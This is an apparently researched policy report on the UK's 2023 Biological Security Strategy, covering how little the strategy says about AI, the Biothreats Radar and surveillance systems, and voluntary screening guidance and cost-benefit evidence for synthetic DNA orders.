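# The UK Biological Security Strategy of 2023 and AI-enabled biological risk

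## What the 2023 strategy is and what it says about AI

The *UK Biological Security Strategy* is the British government's plan for protecting people, animals, plants and the environment from biological harm. In official British usage, "biological security" covers harm that arises naturally (as in a pandemic), by accident (as in a laboratory leak) or through a deliberate attack. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, published the strategy on 12 June 2023. Its goal is that by 2030 the country should be able to withstand many kinds of biological threat and should lead the world in "responsible innovation".

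In the strategy, "responsible innovation" means developing biotechnology while anticipating and limiting its misuse. This matters because much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same research or technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

The strategy mentions artificial intelligence in just nine places, and only one of them presents it as a source of risk.

### Origins

Britain had no single published plan for biological threats until July 2018, when three ministers, from the Home Office and the departments for health and the environment, signed the first version, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018). It gathered existing work on disease, laboratory accidents and weapons into one document, in which the government conceded that coordination between departments had sometimes been weak. The government thought a deliberate attack on the UK unlikely, though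 it expected technology and the spread of scientific knowledge online to give more people the means to carry one out. Freshfields' *UK biological security strategy*, a law firm's note from 2022, mentions "significant criticism" of the 2018 strategy.

Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In March 2021 the government published the Integrated Review, its overall statement of security, defence and foreign policy, which called for a refresh of the 2018 strategy. The review also contained a grimmer forecast: a terrorist group would probably carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. (The two judgements do not quite compare, since the later one covers four kinds of weapon.)

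A public call for evidence followed in February 2022. The UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022) asked about threats over the next ten years, lessons from the pandemic, and whether one person or body should be accountable for the whole field. None of the questions mentioned AI. Officials received 61 responses on behalf of 118 people and organisations, and published a summary, also titled *Biological Security Strategy* (UK Government, 2022). According to the summary, respondents wrote mostly about natural disease because most of them worked on it. The summary mentions AI once, as an example of a field converging with the life sciences whose members needed more training on how others could misuse research.

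The government had planned to publish the strategy in autumn 2022 but released it more than half a year late. *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy* (Dowden, 2023), a letter from Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, to the chair of the Commons science committee, describes it as an update to the 2018 framework with clearer lines of responsibility, not an attempt to reinvent it.

### Pillars, outcomes and who answers for them

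The four pillars are the same as in 2018. What the drafters added in 2023 was a set of 15 numbered outcomes beneath them.

| Pillar | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Understand | 1. A real-time Biothreats Radar, a data tool for tracking outbreaks and incidents; 2. timely access to data; 3. a public information campaign; 4. regular exercises |
| Prevent | 5. World leadership in responsible innovation; 6. stopping states and others from acquiring or using biological weapons; 7. less spread of disease, pests and invasive species; 8. a border that keeps biological threats out |
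| Detect | 9. A national biosurveillance network; 10. rapid roll-out of diagnostic tests; 11. stronger microbial forensics, the work of tracing where a pathogen came from |
| Respond | 12. A coordinated international response; 13. tested response plans; 14. vaccines and treatments within 100 days; 15. the ability to clean up a contaminated site |

Three "enablers" apply to all the pillars: leadership and governance, the science base together with the health and life sciences industries, and international leadership. A summary implementation plan groups the commitments as short, medium or long term.

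The 2023 strategy differs most from its predecessor in governance. Under the 2018 arrangements, a cross-departmental board reported to the National Security Council through the Security Minister. In the call for evidence, 31% of respondents supported a single accountable role or body, while 54% skipped the question. The government partly adopted this idea by making the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, the lead minister for the strategy, who must report to Parliament every year. Under the minister, a senior responsible official oversees delivery to 2030, convenes the departments and reports to the Cabinet committee on national security. A coordination unit in the Cabinet Office supports that official and tracks progress. *UK Biological Security Strategy 2023* (Dowden, 2023), the statement to Parliament on launch day, called this unit a task force. Chief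 scientific advisers from across government provide expert advice, and an outside board from industry and academia is meant to challenge the whole arrangement.

Each outcome also has a lead department. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads Outcome 5, which contains the strategy's one warning about AI, and the Cabinet Office leads most of the Understand pillar.

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and in October McFadden (2024), the new Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, told Parliament that ministers had adopted the previous government's strategy and its 2030 ambition.

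### Whether the £1.5 billion was new money

Press coverage of the launch put the strategy's funding at £1.5 billion a year. That figure comes from the UK Government's press release, *Dowden*, and appears in neither the strategy nor Dowden's statement to Parliament. The release advertises "unprecedented investment" at the top and later describes "spending now more than £1.5 billion each year". The word "now" suggests a running total for programmes that already existed, and the release never calls the money new or additional.

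Within days of the strategy's publication, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) welcomed the sum in *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, but wrote that it was "not clear whether this is newly allocated funding". The 2018 strategy had put annual spending on biological risks at "hundreds of millions of pounds", so either spending grew considerably in five years, which is plausible after a pandemic, or the later figure counted more things. Without a breakdown, nobody outside government can tell which, and there is no good evidence that the money is new.

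The Stack's *Far from watertight UK's new biosecurity strategy has major gaps* (2023) reported the £1.5 billion as funding for the Biothreats Radar alone, but the press release does not support this. In the same article, Paul Blakeley of the Tony Blair Institute more usefully compared the sum with the roughly £410 billion of public money spent responding to Covid-19.

### The nine passages on AI

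Two kinds of AI system matter for biological risk. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots and agents. AI-enabled biological tools are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. The 2023 strategy uses neither term, but the only AI system it describes in any detail is a biological tool.

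| Place in the strategy | Content | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Part One, "The Risks" | "AI-first" drug companies had 18 products in clinical trials by October 2022, up from none in 2020 | Good news, in a list of risks |
| Part One, "The Opportunities" | The life sciences and AI sectors can develop "market leading biosecurity solutions", such as detection systems and vaccines | Opportunity |
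| Understand pillar | Case study of DeepMind's AlphaFold | Opportunity, with a note on precautions |
| Outcome 5 | Uses of AI in drug discovery, gene editing, radiography and other fields | Opportunity |
| Outcome 5 | Biology's convergence with robotics, machine learning and AI creates "new cyberbiosecurity risk" | Risk |
| Outcome 14 | Machine learning and computer-aided design open the way to new drugs and vaccines | Opportunity |
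| Science enabler | AI for population-level health data, among British research strengths | Opportunity |
| Science enabler | AI, among the skills that biological security needs | Capacity to build |
| Glossary | AI as computer systems doing tasks that normally need human intelligence | Neutral |

The strategy oddly lists the drug count among the risks, between the cost of Covid-19 and the laboratory recreation of the extinct horsepox virus, without explaining why a growing pipeline of medicines belongs there. Perhaps the drafters wanted to show how fast the field was moving. A warning based on the count would have fitted naturally in the later section on deliberate misuse, but that section attributes the risk to online information and the growing number of skilled researchers, and doesn't mention AI.

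The strategy gives AlphaFold the most space. DeepMind, a London AI company, built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the protein chain. It does this in minutes and, according to the UK Government, "down to atomic accuracy". DeepMind released the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures, covering nearly every protein known to science. The case study lists benefits for biological security, including work on antibiotic-resistant infections and the search for drug targets. It also records that DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts, in fields including biosecurity and bioethics, before the release. This is the closest the strategy comes to addressing how developers should release powerful biological tools, but the government did not set a general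 expectation that others do the same.

The warning about AI in Outcome 5 is a single sentence, in which the UK Government said that AI, machine learning and robotics had made it possible to automate work in biology, and that this brought "new cyberbiosecurity risk". The paragraph before it covers "potentially extreme risks" from science and technology in general, with the spread of laboratory skills and the possible misuse of synthetic DNA as examples.

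Cyberbiosecurity is the study of weaknesses that appear where biology depends on computers. The Stack quotes an academic definition of it as a "complex ecosystem of security vulnerabilities" where the life sciences, information systems, biosecurity and cybersecurity meet. In a typical case, an intruder gains remote access to an automated plant that makes biological products. The term also covers the irresponsible use of AI techniques in biology, but it is mainly about the security of machines and data, which someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon does not need to breach. The framing was already several years old by then, since the two papers footnoted for the sentence date from 2018 and 2019, before the public release of either AlphaFold's database or ChatGPT.

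Despite the warning, none of the commitments in the summary implementation plan mentions AI or machine learning, though two are related to it. One, under the Understand pillar, is a research package on "advanced analytics, modelling and simulation" for decision-makers, which could well involve AI but concerns the government's own use of it. The other, under Prevent, is a programme to reduce the risks from biodata "without stifling innovation". AI-enabled biological tools learn from biological data, so this commitment probably has the most bearing on them, though the plan does not mention this connection. In the body of the strategy, the government promised to support British strength in AI for health data and to fill gaps in AI skills. Both promises are about increasing AI capability, and neither limits how anyone may use it.

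Language models do not appear at all. The full text contains no mention of them, of chatbots or of any general-purpose AI system.

Even in June 2023, the strategy could have said something about this risk, because specialists expected it to grow and the plan was meant to last until 2030. The call for evidence closed in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the outside evidence came from a time when few people had used such a system. But the strategy mentions building work that began in April 2023 and a global health policy launched that May, so the drafters were still updating it that spring. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 and disclosed that the outside experts who tested it included specialists in biological risk. Warnings about biological tools were also public. The Stack reports that earlier in 2023 Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a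 British think tank, wrote that machine learning "may eventually facilitate the identification" of new and deadlier pathogens and toxins. Her "eventually" was fair, since the evidence was thin and mostly about the future.

### How outsiders received it

Outside reviewers largely liked the strategy, and AI was not a point of dispute. The fullest early reaction came from Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. CSER (2023), on the Cambridge centre's site, summarises this joint response, so this report treats the two as one source. Rose and colleagues were only partly outsiders, because they had contributed to the drafting through the call for evidence and a series of roundtables.

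They praised the new governance and asked for milestones and measurable targets for every outcome by September 2023. Their sharpest criticism was that under Outcome 5 the government wanted to lead the world in responsible innovation but gave "limited detail" on how it would develop sound regulation at home. As a start, they suggested a formal commitment to pursue rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their response mentions AI once, in brackets, as an example of a fast-changing technology landscape. The strategy's own brevity on AI looks less surprising when the people most likely to press the government on AI and biology said so little about it.

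The Center for Global Development's *Britain Backs Biosecurity in its Revitalised National Strategy*, a blog post from the same month, placed more emphasis on AI. According to the post, AI "did not feature at all" in the 2018 strategy, whereas the new one showed a drive to make Britain "a responsible AI hub". The second claim is generous, since the strategy aims for responsible innovation in biotechnology and contains no policy on responsible AI. The post also called for funding "commensurate with the scale of the task" and named the neglect of social science as the one serious omission.

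The UK Government has since published two implementation reports. The first, *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), came out on 8 July 2025, covers the first two years and lists the short-term commitments as delivered. Later government slides, *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026), give the share delivered as 100%. Several of those commitments were to "scope" something or draw up a roadmap, which makes full delivery easier to achieve. The second report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and covers the year from July 2025. In it, ministers reported progress on all 15 outcomes and all three enablers, and expected to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028.

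King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* reviews the first of these reports. It is undated, but the outbreaks it discusses date it to 2026. Its wording about business as usual being over for British biosecurity matches the Center for Global Development's post, and it repeats the complaint about social science, so the two may not be independent judgements. The review finds that the programme has "for the most part, matched ambition with delivery" despite a change of government and a difficult economy, and counts more than a billion pounds for national biosecurity centres among the gains. It is also much blunter about AI than the 2023 strategy, warning that engineering biology and AI-enabled design tools "are lowering the barriers to deliberate misuse".

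## Horizon scanning and the Biothreats Radar

In the strategy's Understand pillar, the government promised a Biothreats Radar that would give a live picture of current outbreaks and incidents. It also promised a yearly forecast of how long-term global trends would affect Britain's biological security, with a redacted version for the public "where possible". The Radar now exists, but the government does not appear to have published any edition of the forecast by December 2026.

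### How the Radar works

The Radar collects what other bodies have found and does no detection of its own. Under the process that the UK Government set out in 2023, expert committees assess diseases in their own fields, such as infections that may pass from animals to people, new respiratory viruses or plant pests. The National Situation Centre, a Cabinet Office unit that has supplied live data on crises since 2021, combines those assessments with other data from inside and outside government. Government analysts and external experts then check the material, which is what the strategy means by "assured by experts". All departments and the devolved governments were to have access to the Radar, with links to ministers and crisis planners.

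The strategy also has a rule that an escalation in any "current, new or emerging" threat triggers a review by decision-makers, who recommend courses of action for ministers to decide on. The government did not define what counts as an escalation or name who calls the review. That leaves room for judgement, which is sensible with unfamiliar diseases, but it also prevents anyone outside government from checking whether officials follow the rule.

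The National Situation Centre released a first version of the Radar to officials in mid-May 2025. According to the UK Government, this version had a page listing every threat being monitored, pages with live updates on individual threats, and pages on health system capacity. In *Disease Control*, a written answer to Parliament that September, Oppong-Asare (2025) still described the centre as "creating" the Radar. By July 2026 the UK Government was calling it a mature tool and said 14 departments and agencies used it, but did not say whether any belonged to the devolved governments.

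Officials have tried out the Biothreats Radar twice, first during Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025. Pegasus was the largest pandemic exercise in British history, with thousands of participants from first responders to ministers. Over three main days, they dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a fictional new enterovirus that spread from an invented island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. The designers kept the details secret so that participants would react much as they would in a real crisis. The government says it "formally validated" the Radar during the exercise but has not published the criteria. It scheduled its report on the exercise for winter 2026.

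The second occasion was a real outbreak of Andes hantavirus on the cruise ship MV Hondius in the South Atlantic in April 2026. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) led a response that included a mobile laboratory on Saint Helena and a military parachute drop of medical help to Tristan da Cunha. The UK Government says officials used the Radar throughout the response, but gives no example of a decision the Radar changed or a warning that came earlier because of it. There is therefore good evidence that the Radar works and that departments use it, but very little evidence of how much it helps. According to the published accounts, neither occasion involved a deliberate release.

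### The forecast that nobody outside government has seen

The forecast was supposed to extend further, to 2030 and beyond, and to cover what global trends would mean for the government's policies, programmes and capabilities. In its response to the strategy, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended that officials preparing it use established methods for horizon scanning and for combining evidence, and involve specialists in connected risks such as climate change.

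Neither implementation report mentions the forecast, perhaps because the 2023 summary implementation plan doesn't name it. The plan refers only to "foresight analytical products", which are among the long-term commitments, so the government could report every short-term commitment as delivered without producing a forecast.

The closest public substitute is the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science prepared it using published evidence, workshops about possible futures, and a map of how the risks affect one another. Six risks come under biosecurity, including the expansion of engineering biology and the growing collection of human biological data. AI has its own entry under technology and cyber security. But the analysis is general, and its introduction says that it "is not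 about predicting the future". Ministers plan a new edition before the end of the Parliament, rather than every year.

The UK Government reported in 2025 that it had also created an internal "all source" assessment of chemical, biological and radiological threats to guide policy across departments. This assessment may contain some of what the forecast was meant to provide. A full forecast may also exist in classified form, since both implementation reports state that some work must remain secret. However, the government could confirm that officials write the forecast every year without revealing anything sensitive, and it has not done so.

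### The systems behind the Radar

The Radar depends on the data it receives, and the government is rebuilding much of the system that supplies it. The UKHSA board paper *National Biosurveillance Network* describes a pilot to link information on the health of people, animals, plants and the environment, starting with UKHSA, the Cabinet Office, the environment department and two animal health bodies. By July 2026 the network had a searchable catalogue of 49 pathogen datasets, but analysts still had to request access to the data, which departments could do through a service the network provided. The government wants to add more than 70 datasets and make sharing the default.

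UKHSA also has a new system for testing wastewater at 31 sites for 12 priority pathogens. During Covid-19, the programme in England sampled more than 300 sewage works but tested for only one virus.

Metagenomic sequencing may be the most important addition. Ordinary laboratory tests look for one or a few suspected microbes. Metagenomics reads all the genetic material in a sample, so doctors don't have to guess the cause first, and it may pick up a new or engineered pathogen. By July 2026, eighteen NHS sites were setting up the service for patients with severe respiratory illness. The UK Government says diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The goal for the year was up to 30 NHS trusts, so the expansion is behind schedule, and the government now hopes to finish it by mid-2027.

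A separate UKHSA programme, mSCAPE, gathers the sequencing data centrally for national surveillance. Eight large hospital sites were sending it data by July 2026. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it received about 900 samples and found microbes suspected of causing disease in more than 90% of them. This is encouraging, but it mostly shows that the method finds something in sick people. It does not show how reliably mSCAPE would distinguish a novel pathogen from familiar ones, or how many false alarms it would raise.

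When a strange pathogen is found, ministers will want microbial forensics to show whether it came from nature, an accident or an attack. The UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, led by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, began with a network of ten laboratories across the human, animal, plant and food sectors. With the Public Health Agency of Canada, it has completed its first "in silico" (computer-based) exercise in detecting genetic engineering. The exercise checked how well current working practice picks up anomalies such as signs of engineering, to establish a baseline. The government has reported the exercise but not the laboratories' results. The laboratories now share one analysis tool and have draft procedures for raising an alert and handling evidence, and the consortium expects to declare an initial operating capability in 2027.

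AI already has a place in several of these systems, as the UK Government reported in July 2026:

| Task | Use of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | UKHSA tools examine resistance to drugs | In use |
| Bird flu | UKHSA tools predict the risk of strains passing from birds to people | In use |
| Food safety | Machine learning models identify the source of *E. coli* | In development |
| Microbial forensics | Outside suppliers build AI tools to detect engineered organisms | Funded, with testing to follow |

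The UKHSA tools are AI-enabled biological tools, the same broad class of system that specialists in misuse worry about. The government also wants to use frontier AI models in surveillance, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a laboratory for defensive uses of AI, backed by up to £300 million. Officials plan to add "automated detection tools" to the Radar, though these tools may or may not involve AI.

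### An outbreak and an AI model compared

Suppose a patient in intensive care has pneumonia that standard tests cannot explain. If the hospital has the metagenomics service, it sequences a sample and has an answer within hours. If it also shares data with UKHSA, analysts there can compare the result with samples from elsewhere. Experts assess the danger to the public while forensic laboratories look for signs of engineering. The National Situation Centre puts the event on the Radar, where other departments see it, and if cases multiply, the escalation rule calls for a review. Parts of this route were unfinished in July 2026, when the government still listed connecting new clinical, air and wastewater data to the Radar among its tasks for the coming year.

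If a company releases an AI model that is far better than earlier ones at helping with biological work, the evidence consists of test results from the developer or from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. These results concern what some user might be able to do later, so there are no illnesses, hospital samples or case counts to monitor.

The Radar has no obvious place for an AI model that could help someone cause an outbreak. In public descriptions, its pages cover diseases and the state of the health system, and it ranks pathogens, not technologies. An analyst could add a note about a model, and the classified material may cover more than is public. The escalation rule is broad enough to apply, since a model could count as an "emerging" threat, but the government has published no threshold for deciding when one does. If somebody used the model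 to cause an outbreak, the Radar would show the outbreak. Forensic work might then show that the pathogen had been engineered, but probably not whether an AI system had helped.

The missing yearly forecast of long-term trends matters more for AI than for influenza, which has committees, laboratories and decades of surveillance behind it. The forecast was the only product in the Understand pillar suited to a threat that has produced no cases to monitor.

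### Who watches the technology

An advisory panel in a different department is mainly responsible for following biotechnology. In 2023 the government promised this panel, the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, to give itself a permanent channel to industry and academia, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set it up that year. The council's remit on AI is clearer than anything in the strategy. When it first met, the government said that members would help ministers understand how people were using AI and new techniques for engineering DNA, what risks these posed and how to reduce them.

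The UK Biosecurity Leadership Council became the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel on 9 January 2025, according to the government's *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council* page. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, chairs the panel, which draws on industry, universities and think tanks. It meets quarterly and had met six times by July 2025. Its discussions helped the department choose five priorities, including horizon scanning and the convergence of engineering biology with AI and automation. A second group of experts has since joined the panel.

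The panel's task includes watching AI and biology together, but it can only advise, and the government has published no horizon scan from it that could replace the forecast. Four meetings a year also seems infrequent given the UK Government's own statement that these technologies are "evolving more rapidly than traditional policy frameworks can adapt".

Other bodies monitor parts of the risk. AISI tests AI models, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory assesses emerging biological hazards for the intelligence agencies and policymakers. Senior officials from across government meet every quarter to discuss the strategy, and they intend to use those meetings to ensure departments' priorities take account of rapid advances in technology. They may consider worrying test results alongside the Radar's information on disease, but no published procedure requires them to. King's College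 London similarly criticised the first implementation report as "light on how to operationalise the strategy" across separate agencies.

### What detection can and cannot do

There is a strong case for spending on detection even so. A sequencing machine reads a pathogen's genes the same way whether the pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory accident or an attacker with an AI model, so officials do not have to predict which AI system will prove dangerous or who will misuse it. The equipment is also useful every winter, whereas a defence built only for attacks might sit idle for decades. The UK Government took this approach in its Biosecurity Frontiers competition, which asked companies and universities for ways to detect threats that are "naturally derived or manmade". In *Rising biosecurity threats make shared science and technology critical for pandemic preparedness*, Ghani argues for early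 detection of both natural and deliberate threats, but warns that the capacity to detect and respond is not keeping pace with the risks.

The government goes further and presents its surveillance and laboratories as "a powerful deterrent to malicious threats". Mauroni (2026), in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, admires the British programme but thinks this belief is faulty. He argues that a group that wants to cause panic will not care that doctors can identify the disease quickly. His example is the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, which killed five people and caused years of national alarm. He would put prevention first for deliberate threats. His argument is convincing for such small groups but weaker for states, which have more to lose if forensic evidence identifies them. The government's original case for microbial forensics rested on that fear of exposure.

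Detection also inevitably comes late. The seven hours begin when a hospital takes a sample, and by then somebody is already seriously ill and may have infected others. Wastewater or air monitoring could give warning some days earlier, but only once the pathogen is already in the environment. To prevent a deliberate release, the government has to act while the attacker is still gathering skills and materials.

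## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is one of those materials. A scientist or an AI model can write a genetic sequence on a computer, but it is only text until somebody turns it into molecules. Laboratories routinely send the file to a commercial supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), from the non-profit research institute RAND Europe, calls this stage "a critical point of control" because a digital design becomes physical material there. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, also describes obtaining synthetic DNA as "a critical point", and has signed an open letter asking US policymakers to make screening mandatory.

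DNA synthesis is a practical point for a check because anybody with a computer can store a sequence, but far fewer organisations can manufacture one. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, report that about four companies control a significant portion of the bulk market, while dozens of smaller firms make longer or more difficult pieces. Benchtop synthesisers complicate screening because they let a laboratory print its own DNA. The UK government's *Rapid Technology Assessment* of synthetic genomics, completed in November 2021, noted that such machines were "lowering the barrier to entry".

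In the 2023 strategy, the government promised a proportionate approach to keeping engineering biology secure. It said this approach "could include" incentives for screening and requirements for benchtop synthesisers, but it committed to neither.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took advice that October at a workshop run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Report launch*, by Nelson and Rose, sets out the resulting recommendations in four stages. The government would first publish guidance, then provide shared tools such as screening databases, then establish best practice through testing. In the final stage, it would make screening a legal duty, with financial incentives to help companies comply.

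### What the 2024 guidance asks of suppliers

The government took the first of those steps on 8 October 2024, when DSIT published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The guidance is voluntary and covers everyone in the UK who makes, resells or uses synthetic DNA or RNA, as well as the makers of benchtop synthesis machines. It lists AI among the developments that may make wider access to synthetic DNA more dangerous, a link absent from the 2023 strategy.

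For an ordinary order, the checks run as follows:

1. The supplier establishes who is buying and why. Customers give a name, an address and a statement of purpose, plus at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication record, a VAT number or the name of their institution's biosafety officer. The supplier asks them to update this information at least every 18 months.
2. The supplier screens the sequence itself. At a minimum, this applies to any DNA or RNA of 50 nucleotides or more. (Nucleotides are the "letters" of genetic code, and a gene usually has hundreds or thousands of them.)
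3. Software compares the order with known sequences and finds the closest match. If that match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the supplier treats it as a sequence of concern.
4. The supplier tells the customer about the match and follows up, asking for proof of any notification or licence that the law demands and checking that the intended use is legitimate.
5. If doubts remain, the supplier refuses the order and reports it to the Metropolitan Police.

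Suppliers should keep customer details for at least three years, along with records of every sequence of concern and the reasons for filling or refusing the order.

DSIT chose the closest-match method to limit false alarms, since dangerous microbes share many sequences with harmless ones. A sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism does not count as a sequence of concern. Suppliers may use another method if they judge it better. AI-designed sequences can be harder to detect with checks that depend on resemblance to known agents. DSIT acknowledged that existing methods face challenges in general, and invited universities and companies to develop more accurate ones.

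Benchtop manufacturers have a longer list of duties, because after the sale no supplier sees what the buyer prints. They should sell machines that can make sequences of concern only to customers whose legitimacy they have verified, and build in sequence screening and a way to authenticate users. They should also keep track of machines that change hands. If a machine runs only on the manufacturer's own chemicals, the manufacturer should check buyers of those chemicals, even those who bought the machine before the guidance existed. DSIT "encouraged" manufacturers to have their machines log what they make, which is weaker than the "should" it used elsewhere.

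### Which duties were already law

Britain already had strict laws on dangerous biological material in 2024, but they applied mostly to people who held or used it, while the new guidance was mainly about people who sold it.

| Duty | Who has it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Home Office before keeping or using listed pathogens, toxins or their harmful nucleic acids | Laboratory | Law, under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001; up to five years in prison |
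| Hold a licence for listed animal pathogens, including DNA that could produce one | Laboratory | Law |
| Get permission for work involving genetic modification | Laboratory | Law |
| Assess and control the risk to workers from harmful substances | Employer | Law |
| Obtain a licence to export controlled items | Exporter | Law |
| Never develop or acquire a biological weapon | Everyone | Law, under the Biological Weapons Act 1974; up to life in prison |
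| Check the customer's identity and purpose | Supplier | Guidance |
| Screen the sequence, follow up and report suspicious orders | Supplier | Guidance |
| Build screening into benchtop machines | Manufacturer | Guidance |

DSIT's guidance is unclear about whether suppliers are legally obliged to ask for proof of Home Office notification when an order contains a listed sequence. DSIT wrote that they "must" ask, but it used the phrase "legal requirement" only for the duties of users.

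### How a vaccine laboratory's order passes the checks

A British university group developing a vaccine against a virus listed under the 2001 Act might order the gene for one of the virus's surface proteins. The gene cannot cause an infection on its own, but the order would still set off the checks.

The supplier dealt with the group last year, so it already has a name, an address, a stated purpose and the biosafety officer's details, all less than 18 months old. Its software finds that the ordered sequence most closely matches the regulated virus. The supplier tells the group that the order contains a sequence of concern and asks what the gene is for. A well-prepared group will have explained this when placing the order, as DSIT recommends.

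The supplier must then consider the 2001 Act, which covers nucleic acids that can produce the infectious microbe or make another organism more harmful. A single surface gene may not be covered. If it is, the supplier asks for proof that the group has notified the Home Office. A laboratory that also keeps the live virus should already have this proof. In either case, the supplier checks that the project is legitimate. The group's explanation fits its published work, so a member of staff approves the order and records the reasons.

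The check means some paperwork for the group and perhaps a delay. RAND Europe assumed that checking a flagged order costs the supplier €100, and thought better tools could make the real figure lower. If the customer had refused to prove its identity or had been unable to explain the project plausibly, the supplier would have had good reason to turn the order down.

The supplier did all of this voluntarily. If the group had chosen a company that does not screen orders, it could have received the same gene without being asked any questions, and only the group would have had legal duties.

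### Evidence on uptake and cost

It is not publicly known how many British suppliers follow the guidance. DSIT commissioned RAND Europe to find out through two online surveys, one for suppliers and one for users. Suppliers had until 30 January 2026 to answer questions about their current practices and what helped or hindered them. RAND Europe promised that it would not share individual answers with DSIT and that admitting to little or no screening would have no negative consequences. These assurances probably made the answers more honest. But taking part was optional, and companies that screen carefully had more reason to reply, so the results are likely to overstate how well the sector screens.

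In July 2026 the UK Government reported that it had surveyed stakeholders and would use the findings to update its approach, but it gave no figures. Neither DSIT nor RAND Europe appears to have published the results. The other available evidence is older or less specific. The UK government's 2021 assessment found that most but not all suppliers screened orders. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, but that estimate is not for Britain.

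Better estimates are available of whether screening is worth the money, although they depend heavily on assumptions. In December 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a cost-benefit analysis of compulsory UK screening for synthetic DNA and RNA longer than 50 base pairs (pairs of matching nucleotides on opposite strands). According to Hovde and colleagues, the analysis followed the standard government method and found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. The benefits came from making pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents less likely, and screening remained good value under most reasonable assumptions.

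I would not rely too heavily on the £3.50 figure. Calculating it requires estimates of how often rare disasters will happen, how much damage they will do and what share of them screening would prevent, and there is very little historical data on any of these. The centre had also hosted the workshop that recommended compulsory screening two years earlier, so it already had a view on the question. Still, the basic reasoning is sound. Checks are cheap and a pandemic is enormously expensive, so screening does not have to prevent many disasters to pay for itself.

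RAND Europe reached a similar conclusion for the European Union, with higher figures. It compared three policies over ten years and counted both compliance costs and the value of legitimate research that screening might delay or drive abroad. Voluntary guidance produced an average net benefit of €193 million a year. Making screening a condition of EU research funding raised this to about €1.1 billion, and a law covering the whole market raised it to about €4.6 billion, or €6 of benefit for every €1 spent. (Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, helped to pay for the study.)

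The gap between voluntary and compulsory screening matters more than the exact sums. In this model, the law is worth more than twenty times as much as guidance, because screening works much better when it covers nearly all suppliers. If one supplier in five does not check, a person refused by the other four can still buy from the fifth. However, the result depends on guesses about behaviour, including how many times an attacker would try again after a refusal.

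Ministers have not said publicly what they think of the British analysis. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's assessment of it. Vallance (2026), in *Genetics*, replied on 11 February that the centre had presented its findings to DSIT and to the advisory panel he chairs, and that DSIT was still monitoring the uptake, "impact and effectiveness" of the voluntary guidance. He gave no opinion on the figures or on whether screening should be compulsory.

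### The case for compulsion

The UK government can revise guidance faster than an Act of Parliament, which is useful when the technology changes every year, and guidance puts little pressure on an industry that ministers want to grow. A voluntary approach also made sense if the danger was slight, and the government defended it on the grounds that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". By July 2026, however, the government was describing biological threats to the country as "more significant and complex" than before, which makes that defence harder to sustain.

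Voluntary screening puts the suppliers that do it at a commercial disadvantage. They have higher costs and sometimes slower deliveries than suppliers that do not screen, while everybody shares the security benefit. RAND Europe warns that customers may move their orders to companies or countries with weaker checks, and that over time this discourages even suppliers who believe in screening. A legal duty to screen would remove that disadvantage, at least between companies selling in the same market.

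Small firms have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of screening software and specialist staff. Hovde and colleagues, who want compulsory screening in the United States, reply that free screening tools already exist and that small companies tend to make specialised products for customers they know well, so a law could let them keep simpler records. They also found in interviews that the greatest cost for most companies came from uncertainty over what counted as "good enough" screening. This finding supports setting a clear standard, but voluntary guidance can also provide one. Companies using free software would still have to pay skilled staff to review flagged orders, which Hovde and colleagues say can be the more expensive part of screening.

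Nelson and Rose proposed four stages in which government databases and tested standards would come before any legal duty, so that suppliers would not bear the whole burden. In its 2024 guidance, DSIT invited others to develop a database of sequences of concern and did not offer to provide one. A law passed before the databases and standards exist would probably burden small companies most.

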